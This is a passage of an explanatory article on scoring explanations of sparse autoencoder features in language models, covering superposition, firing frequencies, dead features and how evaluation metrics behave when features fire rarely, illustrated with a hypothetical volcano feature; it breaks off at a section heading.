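# How to evaluate sparse autoencoder features when they activate rarely

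## What is being evaluated: features, explanations and rare events

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a long list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero on any given input. Many features track something a person can name, such as a bridge, a programming error or a scientific field. This has made SAEs a popular tool in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. People or language models name the features by looking at examples, and the names can be wrong, so researchers need ways to score them. But a typical feature is zero on almost every input, so a score that counts every input equally mostly reflects the inputs where the feature is zero.

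### Neurons, and why they mix concepts

The larger network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The function's output is the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes new activations at every token.

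The easiest neuron to interpret would respond to only one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the concept blue as an example. The neuron's activation would be large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing it by hand would move the model's output towards or away from blue things. Some neurons come close to this, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model trained for the study, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

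The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own pattern of activity across many neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawback. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles. With more concepts than that, some directions overlap, and reading off one concept also picks up a little of any overlapping concept present on the same input. If each concept is rare, two overlapping ones seldom appear together, so this interference does little harm. But each neuron takes part in many directions, so it responds to many concepts.

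Neurons can also mix concepts without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that feature directions at right angles to one another still produce polysemantic neurons if they don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues give another reason, using the example of a network with one neuron that is either on or off. The network meets four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is right a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to train models with very few active neurons, down to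 one at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

An SAE leaves the network alone and looks for the directions afterwards. Let $x$ be the activations at one place in the network at one token, a list of $D$ numbers. The encoder turns $x$ into $F$ feature values, where $F$ is the width of the SAE and is usually much larger than $D$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

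The decoder then builds an approximation of the original activations from those values:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned numbers, and $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. Each feature value is thus an amount of one fixed direction, and the reconstruction adds those amounts up. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

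$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature values with weight $\lambda$, which pushes the SAE to explain each token with few features. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the derivative of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly. The directions $d_i$ are usually fixed at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every feature value, lengthen every direction to compensate, and lower its loss without using fewer features.

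Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A Top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. In all of these designs, a feature fires on a token when its final value there is above zero.

Bricken and colleagues worked mainly with 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported on SAEs with between 1,048,576 and 33,554,432 features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token. One feature fires at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The training loss doesn't specify what any feature should represent, and training produces each feature as a direction and a column of numbers,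 without a name. Someone therefore has to look at the tokens where the feature fires most strongly and write a short description of what they have in common, which is called the explanation.

### Three questions that need different tests

"Is this feature any good?" can mean several things, and a test that answers one of them may be useless for another.

A test of how well an explanation fits a feature takes the feature as given, however odd it is, so only the explanation can be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) apply a strict standard, treating an explanation as the claim that a neuron fires on all and only the inputs it describes. Even by this standard, a polysemantic neuron can have an excellent explanation. "Citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean text" might score well for the neuron that Bricken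 and colleagues found, though hardly anyone would choose that neuron as a useful unit of analysis.

How well a feature tracks a concept is a property of the feature. *Position* (2025) defines a concept as a characteristic that may or may not be present in an input. An interpretable feature is one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature for harmful requests. Every text that activates the feature may be a harmful request, but the feature may also fail to activate on many other harmful requests, and examining only the texts that activate it won't reveal those failures.

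Treating these two questions as one does little harm with neurons, because a neuron is part of the network, so if it doesn't match its description, the description is wrong. An SAE feature is a learned approximation, and as Tian and colleagues point out, a mismatch may equally mean that the SAE has learned a defective feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from pictures of birds, in which the attribute "striped belly" can split into one feature for stripes and one for bellies. Neither feature tracks the attribute well, yet a person could describe each of them accurately.

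Judging a whole SAE is harder still, because there is no agreed target. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no gold standard and use the training loss instead. That loss can be badly misleading. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers over 200 SAEs, gives the hypothetical example of an infinitely wide SAE in which one feature fires per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly, in effect by memorising each activation pattern, but nobody would learn anything from it. *SAEBench* therefore measures four things: how well single features match known concepts, how well people or language models can understand the features, how faithful the reconstruction is, and how cleanly the SAE separates independent concepts.

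A further question is whether the network uses the feature at all, which requires a different kind of experiment. Shi and colleagues stress that an accurate description of when a feature fires doesn't settle this. Huang and colleagues altered the activations of neurons with high-scoring explanations and found little or no effect of the kind the explanations implied. Scores that compare firings with concepts can't show whether the network uses a feature, and they are also the scores that rarity distorts most directly.

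### Two lists over the same inputs

Researchers score explanations in different ways. Some show pictures to paid raters, and others ask a language model to guess activations token by token. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost all of these scores have the same form. The evaluator runs the network on a set of inputs and records a unit's activation on each one. A unit is anything in a network that gives one number per input, such as a neuron or an SAE feature. The evaluator then records, for the same inputs in the same order, whether the concept in the explanation is present. The score is a function of these two lists.

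They fitted 19 earlier studies into this scheme. The studies differ in the formula for comparing the lists, in the choice of inputs, and in what counts as one input, which can be a whole text, a token or a pixel. They also differ in the source of the concept list, which can be human raters, an existing labelled dataset, a model's guesses, or freshly generated inputs that should contain the concept. A poor choice in any one of these can make an evaluation unreliable.

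Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scheme with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron that responds to pets gives the list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The explanation "dog" gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the explanation "animal" gives six ones. When both lists contain only ones and zeros, each input falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

| | Explanation covers the input | Explanation does not cover it |
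|---|---|---|
| **Unit fires** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Unit is silent** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Huang and colleagues found both kinds of error when they checked a neuron with the explanation "days of the week". The neuron activated on "Wednesday", a true positive. It did not activate on "Thursday", which is a false positive because the explanation covers Thursday. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which is a false negative because the sentence contains no day of the week.

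Two ratios summarise the errors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of inputs covered by the explanation that also make the unit fire. Recall is the share of the unit's firings that the explanation covers. For the pets neuron, "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, because it is too narrow and misses the cat. "Animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, because it is too broad. Neither formula includes true negatives.

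The two names are not used consistently across the literature. The definitions above treat the unit's firings as the truth and the explanation as the prediction, which Oikarinen and colleagues call the simulation framing. One can also treat the concept as the truth and the unit as a classifier for it, which swaps false positives with false negatives and precision with recall. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, follows this classifier convention. Klotz and colleagues follow it too, and recommend a matching score that favours precision over recall, which in the simulation framing means favouring recall over precision. Templeton and colleagues use a third pair of names.

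| Ratio | Explanation predicts the unit | Unit classifies the concept | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the inputs where the unit fires, the share with the concept | recall | precision | specificity |
| Of the inputs with the concept, the share where the unit fires | precision | recall | sensitivity |

"Specificity" is especially easy to misread, because in ordinary statistics it means the share of real negatives that are correctly classified as negative. From here on, precision and recall have the meanings in the second column of the table.

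### A feature that fires on 100 tokens in a million

The pets neuron fires on half of the six animal pictures, but SAE features fire far less often. For a more realistic example, suppose a researcher runs a language model and its SAE over 1,000,000 tokens of text. One feature fires on 100 of them, always at the name of a volcano, and the text contains no other volcano names. Its firing frequency is 0.01%, which is not extreme. In the smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 of the 1,048,576 features are active on an average token, so the average firing frequency is below 0.03%.

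We can compare four candidate explanations. "Names of volcanoes" is correct. "Names of Italian volcanoes" is too narrow because it covers only 50 of the 100 firings. "Names of mountains" is too broad because it covers all 100 firings and another 100 tokens for ordinary mountains, on which the feature does not fire. The fourth explanation is "this feature never fires".

| Explanation | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | Tokens judged correctly |
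|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of volcanoes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 999,900 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Names of Italian volcanoes | 50 | 0 | 50 | 999,900 | 1 | 0.5 | 99.995% |
| Names of mountains | 100 | 100 | 0 | 999,800 | 0.5 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | 100 | 999,900 | undefined | 0 | 99.99% |

Precision and recall clearly distinguish the four explanations. (Precision is undefined for "Never fires" because it covers no tokens, so the formula divides zero by zero.) The last column, the share of tokens on which the explanation and the feature agree, barely differs between them. Nearly all of that agreement comes from true negatives, which any explanation that covers few tokens gets right.

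Weather forecasters ran into the same problem. In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that over 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the United States were correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). His figure included correct forecasts of no tornado. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather and climate research centre, shows that these correct negatives far outnumber the other three combinations of forecast and outcome, and that the same forecasts were a 36% improvement on random chance.

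The volcano feature shows the problem more clearly, because one candidate explanation, "never fires", contains no information about the feature beyond its rarity. On the six animal pictures, "never fires" would be right only half the time, and nobody would take it seriously. On the million tokens, it is wrong about all 100 firings but still right on 99.99% of tokens. This accuracy ties with that of "names of mountains", even though "names of mountains" covers every volcano.

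## How often neurons and SAE features fire, and why

A language model's design doesn't fix how often its neurons fire, and measured rates range from never to almost always. For SAE features, however, the mean firing frequency is exactly L0, the average number of features that fire on one token, divided by the width, the total number of features. Developers usually publish both numbers. In most SAEs the mean is a few percent or less, and the typical feature fires even less often.

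### Neurons that never fire

The best-known measurements come from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied OPT, a family of open language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron either outputs exactly zero or fires. They ran the models on over 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia, Reddit comments, computer code, court documents and medical abstracts. Many neurons were "dead", meaning they never fired on any of this text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead.

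The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often. Many of these remaining neurons were token detectors, which fire on one to five specific tokens and almost nothing else. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. One responds to "weather" in its various spellings, and another to "he", "him" and "himself".

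Newer models show a similar split between early and late layers. *Aurora* (2026) reports that a large share of the neurons in the early layers of Rnj-1, an open-weight language model, are dead, but the share stays below 0.1% beyond layer ten. In Laguna-XS.2, another open-weight model, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer are dead. *Aurora* uses its own criteria for dead neurons, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the OPT figures.

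The two studies explain the dead neurons differently. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent shallow patterns such as individual words. These are limited in number, so a large model can dedicate separate neurons to many of them. A dead neuron might then respond to a pattern too rare to appear in the 20 million tokens tested. *Aurora* attributes dead neurons to training, specifically to the uneven weight updates of Muon, a popular optimiser. Over 99% of the dead neurons in Rnj-1 were dead on all four datasets tested, which covered code, mathematics and ordinary language. A neuron reserved for a rare pattern in code should have fired on code, so the training explanation looks stronger for Rnj-1, although Muon can't explain the dead neurons in OPT, which is older than Muon.

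### Why living neurons differ so much

The simplest reason firing rates vary is that ordinary training rewards good predictions of the next token and has no term for firing rates. A neuron can fire on one token in a million or on most of them, if that helps the predictions. Adding such a term changes the rates. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes language models trained with an L1 penalty on their own neurons, the same kind of penalty that many SAEs use. Activity settled at a low level after about a billion tokens. At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of the neurons didn't fire at all during a training step of just over a million tokens, and stronger penalties increased that share.

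A neuron's firing rate also depends on how many concepts it mixes. If a neuron fires whenever concept A or concept B is present, and at no other time, its firing frequency is

$$p = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the share of tokens with both concepts. For rare concepts that seldom occur together, the last term is close to zero and the rates simply add up. Bricken and colleagues provide a suitable example. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data. They searched for the neuron whose activity best matched their SAE's Arabic feature, and found one that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A token rarely belongs to two languages at once, so a neuron that covered ten languages as common as Arabic would fire on about 1.3% of tokens.

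This could also explain why the later layers of OPT have no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues argue that those layers represent far more fine-grained meanings than they have neurons, so few meanings can have a dedicated neuron. But they didn't count the concepts per neuron, so this explanation fits the data but hasn't been tested. The sum is also only approximate, because in a real neuron one concept can push the activation below zero and cancel the effect of another.

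Even neurons that respond to a single concept would fire at very different rates, because some concepts appear much more often than others. In ordinary English, the OPT neuron for "he" and "him" has far more chances to fire than the neuron for "weather". Concept frequencies in natural data roughly follow a power law, in which a few concepts are very common and many are rare. *SynthSAEBench* uses this kind of distribution in its artificial data by default.

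Some information is useful at every token. To predict a full stop, for example, a model has to keep track of how far into the sentence it is. Voita and colleagues found neurons whose firing depends on a token's position in the text and hardly at all on the text's content. Some fire if and only if the position falls within certain ranges. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons together cover every position. A neuron that covers a wide range of positions fires often, even when the concepts in the text are rare.

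Many models don't use ReLU, and their firing rates depend on a threshold that the researcher picks. GELU, a common alternative, is a smoothed version of ReLU that lets small negative values through. Bhattacharya and Bojar (2024), in *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behavior in LLMs*, counted every non-zero value as firing in XGLM, a family of GELU models, and found an average firing frequency close to 100% in all layers except those near the output. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) calls a neuron in such models dead if its values always stay between −0.1 and 0.1.

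Whether a GELU neuron counts as firing on a token can depend on the rule used. When the input to GELU is −1, the output is about −0.16. That counts as firing if the rule is any non-zero value, or any value outside the band from −0.1 to 0.1, but not if the value must be above zero. An input of −3 gives about −0.004, which counts only under the non-zero rule. A firing rate for a GELU neuron therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

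*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs", where sparsity means how few units are needed to account for a behaviour. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects. This result doesn't show how often each of those neurons fires on ordinary text, so it doesn't contradict the points above.

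### How an SAE pushes firing rates down

SAE training does put a price on firing. With the L1 penalty, we can work out when it pays for a feature to fire. Take one feature with a direction $d$ of length 1, and let $r$ be the part of the activations that the other features leave unexplained. If the feature takes the value $f$, its share of the loss is

$$\lVert r - f d \rVert^2 + \lambda f = \lVert r \rVert^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot d) + f^2 + \lambda f$$

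For $f \geq 0$, this is smallest at

$$f = \max\left(0,\; r \cdot d - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

So the feature should stay at zero unless its direction is present with strength greater than $\lambda/2$. A larger $\lambda$ raises this threshold, so the feature fires on fewer tokens. Training pushes the encoder toward this optimum, although its single layer only approximates it. The formula also shows that when a feature does fire, its activation is too small by $\lambda/2$.

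TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage because they keep some values unchanged and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU's thresholds also remove many weak values that a plain ReLU would keep. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, points out that these values may be false positives and raise L0.

Ayonrinde also compares the designs using a grid with one row per token and one column per feature, where a mark shows that a feature fires on a token. A TopK SAE allows $k$ marks in each row but sets no limit on the columns, so one feature can fire on most tokens while another never fires. BatchTopK, a later variant, limits only the total number of marks in a batch of tokens, so difficult tokens can have more features than easy ones. Ayonrinde considers an SAE that instead limits the columns and lets every feature fire equally often.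 He settled on unequal column limits because the features of existing SAEs fire at very different frequencies.

### Mean firing frequency equals L0 divided by width

The same grid gives the mean firing frequency. Let $a_{it}$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires on token $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, with $N$ tokens and $F$ features. The firing frequency of feature $i$ is $p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t a_{it}$, and averaging over all features gives

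$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i = \frac{1}{F}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{F} a_{it} = \frac{L_0}{F}$$

Both sums count the same marks, the first by column and the second by row. The result requires no assumptions about the features and holds for any SAE design, as long as L0 and the frequencies come from the same tokens.

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models, shows how much an SAE's width affects how often its features fire. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists an SAE for layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model with 16,384 features and an average L0 of 82, so its mean firing frequency is 82/16,384, or about 0.5%. It also lists one for the same layer with 1,048,576 features and an average L0 of 107, so the mean is about 0.01%, the same as for the imaginary volcano feature. The mean is lower because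 the second SAE has 64 times as many features, but only about 30% more of them fire on each token.

The choice of L0 also affects how often features fire. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the download page for these SAEs, offers versions with about a million features and average L0 values of 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207. Their mean firing frequencies range from about 0.002% to 0.02%. A feature's rarity therefore depends partly on the settings the SAE's developers chose, not only on the language model.

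Some SAEs are less sparse. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) surveyed more than 600 SAEs, each with roughly 4,000 to 128,000 features. The table gives their medians for five designs. In a Gated SAE, a separate part of the encoder determines which features fire.

| Design | L0 | L0 / width (mean firing frequency) | Firing frequency of the most active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 49 | 0.30% | 75% |
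| TopK | 100 | 0.61% | 60% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 354 | 2.17% | at least 99% |
| JumpReLU | 682 | 3.05% | at least 99% |
| Gated | 1,383 | 17.34% | at least 99% |

The high figures for JumpReLU and Gated probably have little to do with the designs themselves. Zhang and Wang trained many of the SAEs with settings borrowed from other language models, and they suspect that the penalties didn't transfer well. TopK doesn't have this problem because $k$ fixes the number of active features. Still, L0 divided by width is worth computing before assuming that a "sparse" autoencoder's features fire rarely.

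### Why the typical feature is rarer than the mean

A few very active features pull the mean up, so most features lie below it. Ayonrinde ranked the features of published SAEs by firing frequency and found that a Zipf curve, a kind of power law, fits them closely ($R^2 = 0.982$, where 1 is a perfect fit). The frequency at rank $r$ is roughly

$$p_r \propto \frac{1}{(r+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

For GPT-2 he estimates $\alpha \approx 1.0$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar exponents, from 1.00 to 1.20, in three TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features. Their fits are looser, with $R^2$ between 0.868 and 0.887.

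We can use Ayonrinde's two constants to estimate how often the median feature fires. Its frequency relative to the mean depends only on the shape of the curve and the number of features. The median feature fires at about a quarter of the mean frequency in an SAE with 16,384 features, and about a sixth in one with 1,048,576.

| Gemma Scope SAE | Mean firing frequency | Estimated median | Firings of the median feature per million tokens |
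|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features, L0 of 82 | 0.50% | 0.13% | about 1,300 |
| 1,048,576 features, L0 of 107 | 0.010% | 0.0017% | about 17 |

On this estimate, 87% of the features in the smaller SAE and 92% in the larger one fire less often than the mean rate. These numbers are rough, because the constants come from a different language model and the curve gives the top two or three features impossible rates above 100%. But the conclusion that most features fire well below the mean rate doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

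One feature in the smaller SAE, for the word "density" and related terms, fires on 0.216% of tokens, according to Neuronpedia. That is less than half the mean, but on the fitted curve it would rank in the most active third of features.

Both studies also found that the rarest features fire even less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde suggests this happens because features that seldom fire get few updates during training, so they improve slowly, become less useful, and fire even less. He calls a feature "dying" if it is among the rarest quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for its rank. If he is right, the bottom of the ranking contains some features for rare concepts and some that are undertrained.

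A feature can fire rarely and still be interpretable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between firing frequency and interpretability in a sample of 500,000 data points. One feature, for a raised half of the diaphragm, fired on 159 of them (0.03%), and its explanation reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.97.

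### Features that fire all the time

At the other end of the ranking are dense features, which typically fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Although SAEs are supposed to produce rare features, dense ones seem to come from the model's activations rather than from SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took the directions of all features that fired on more than 10% of tokens, removed those directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features, but it should have had plenty if training itself produced them.

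As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features and trained another SAE. This time the dense features came back. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model's activations, although it doesn't show what any of them means.

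Most SAE features that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction, which may help explain why they fire so often. A feature's value can't be negative, so one feature can represent only one side of a signal that varies in both directions, but a pair can represent both. If the signal is positive about half the time, each feature in the pair will fire on up to half of all tokens.

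Sun and colleagues also worked out what many dense features do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, much like the position neurons in OPT. Others affect how certain the model is about the next token. In the last layers, some raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter, and the feature for R fires on 16% of tokens.

The hardest dense features to describe are in the middle layers. They fire on long stretches of text and seem to track the current topic. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether the distinction depends on the text, Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one feature of a pair and had a language model judge which feature's example texts the output resembled. For the best pairs, the judge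 was undecided in only 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. An evaluator who expects one fixed explanation for every text would probably score such a feature as uninterpretable.

Features that fire on nearly every token are much less common. In the survey by Zhang and Wang, the median share of features that fire on more than 90% of tokens was between 0.02% and 0.04%, or about three to seven features in an SAE with 16,384. The highest share was 10.18%, in a JumpReLU SAE. Those features alone put its mean firing frequency above 9%.

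### Dead and ultra-rare features

SAE features can be dead too, and wide SAEs often have many dead features. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this standard, about 2% of features were dead in their SAE with one million features, 35% in the one with four million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. Dead features lower the mean firing frequency because they add to the width without adding to L0. In the largest SAE, with fewer than 300 active features per token, the mean is below 0.0009% over all features and below about 0.0026% over those that aren't dead.

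Dead features waste space in an SAE. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the share of features that die ranges from under 5% to over 95%, depending on the model under study. The worst cases were mostly vision and biology models, in which some activations are large and nearly constant across inputs. For all the language models in the study, it was possible to train SAEs with no dead features.

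To revive dead features, Bricken and colleagues checked four times during training for features that had not fired in the past 12,500 steps, about 100 million tokens. They then reset each one to point in the direction of an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. A later method adds a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the other features leave out. Ayonrinde extends this loss to dying features, so that training can revive them before they stop firing.

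Whether a feature counts as dead depends on how long one looks. If a feature fires with frequency $p$, independently on each token, the chance of seeing no firings in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

Zhang and Wang used a sample of about 12,000 tokens for one of their analyses. A feature that fires on 0.001% of tokens has an 88% chance of never firing in a sample that small, and they acknowledge that such features are often labelled dead. The sample would miss even the volcano feature, which fires on 0.01% of tokens, about 29% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one firing, a sample needs about $3/p$ tokens, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature fires. That is 30,000 tokens for the volcano feature and 300,000 for the rarer one. Real text requires larger samples, because a rare word tends to occur several times in one document and not at all in thousands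 of others.

Some researchers use much longer windows for this reason. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts dead features over 10 to 50 million tokens and warns that counts from a single training batch often mark rare but meaningful features as dead.

Setting a minimum frequency instead of requiring complete silence causes a different problem, because it also counts features that fire rarely as dead. On a sample of about 122,000 tokens, Zhang and Wang found hardly any features that never fired. When they counted every feature below 0.1% as dead, the median share of dead features rose to as much as 80% in some designs. In the Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, the mean firing frequency is 0.01%, so at most about a tenth of the features can reach 0.1%. The same cut-off would count at least 90% of them as dead, including the volcano feature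 if it were there.

Some features that fire occasionally are still not worth explaining. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the firing frequencies in one of their SAEs on a logarithmic scale, they found two clusters. Almost all the features in the cluster centred near one firing in 100,000 tokens were interpretable, but almost none were in the cluster centred near one in 10 million. They believe this ultra-low-frequency cluster is an artefact of SAE training. More of its features died with longer training, which suggests that many of them were already in the process of dying.

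In that SAE, a cut-off between the clusters would remove most of the bad features and keep the good ones. This doesn't work for every SAE, because the clusters often overlap in SAEs with many features and a strong L1 penalty. Bricken and colleagues could still separate the clusters there, but only by combining each feature's firing frequency with its bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

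## What each metric does as a feature becomes rarer

Discarding dead and ultra-rare features still leaves many that fire on about one token in 10,000. For these features, a useless explanation gets nearly the same accuracy as a good one, as the volcano example showed. There are many other metrics, including some meant for imbalanced data, but several of them also barely change in response to one kind of error when firings are rare.

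### How the metrics work

Four common metrics use only the cells of the confusion matrix.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | $(TP+TN)/(TP+FP+FN+TN)$ |
| Balanced accuracy | $\tfrac12\left[TP/(TP+FN) + TN/(TN+FP)\right]$ |
| F1 | $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$ |

Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of inputs correctly excluded by the explanation among those where the feature doesn't fire, so always predicting "doesn't fire" scores 0.5 for any feature. IoU is the number of inputs where the feature fires and the explanation applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. F1 and IoU both ignore true negatives. Since F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), they always rank explanations in the same order.

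Explanations can also come with graded scores, for example when a language model estimates how likely each token is to make the feature fire. Turning these scores into yes-or-no predictions requires a cutoff, but AUC and AUPRC use every possible cutoff instead of choosing one. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, $FP/(FP+TN)$, the share of silent inputs that the explanation wrongly covers. It equals the probability that a random firing input scores higher than a random silent one, counting ties as half.

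AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. If $P_i$ and $R_i$ are the precision and recall at the $i$-th cutoff, starting from the strictest, then

$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 for any feature, but an AUPRC of about $g$, the feature's firing frequency.

Other metrics use the unit's actual values. Let $a_i$ be its activation on input $i$ and $c_i$ the explanation's prediction, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar c$. Pearson correlation is

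$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values. Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it.

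### Scores for the four volcano explanations

The volcano feature fires on 100 of 1,000,000 tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose its value is always 1 when it fires.

| Metric | Names of volcanoes | Names of Italian volcanoes | Names of mountains | Never fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
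| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.5 | undefined |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AUPRC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | undefined |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | undefined |

Balanced accuracy is clearly better than accuracy here. It gives "never fires" a low score and lowers the score of "Italian volcanoes" for missing half the firings. But it gives "names of mountains" an almost perfect score, although the feature is silent on half the tokens that explanation covers. Those 100 false positives are only 0.01% of the 999,900 silent tokens, so they barely change the half of the average that measures accuracy on silent tokens. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020), a paper on evaluating classifiers, notes that balanced accuracy can't detect poor precision when the classes are imbalanced.

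Mean activation difference has the opposite weakness. "Italian volcanoes" misses 50 firings, but they are averaged over almost a million tokens without the concept, so the mean activation there stays close to zero. The metric also has no fixed upper limit. Doubling all of a feature's activations doubles its score, so a high score may only reflect large activations.

The last five metrics in the table penalise both errors about equally.

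### Removing and adding labels

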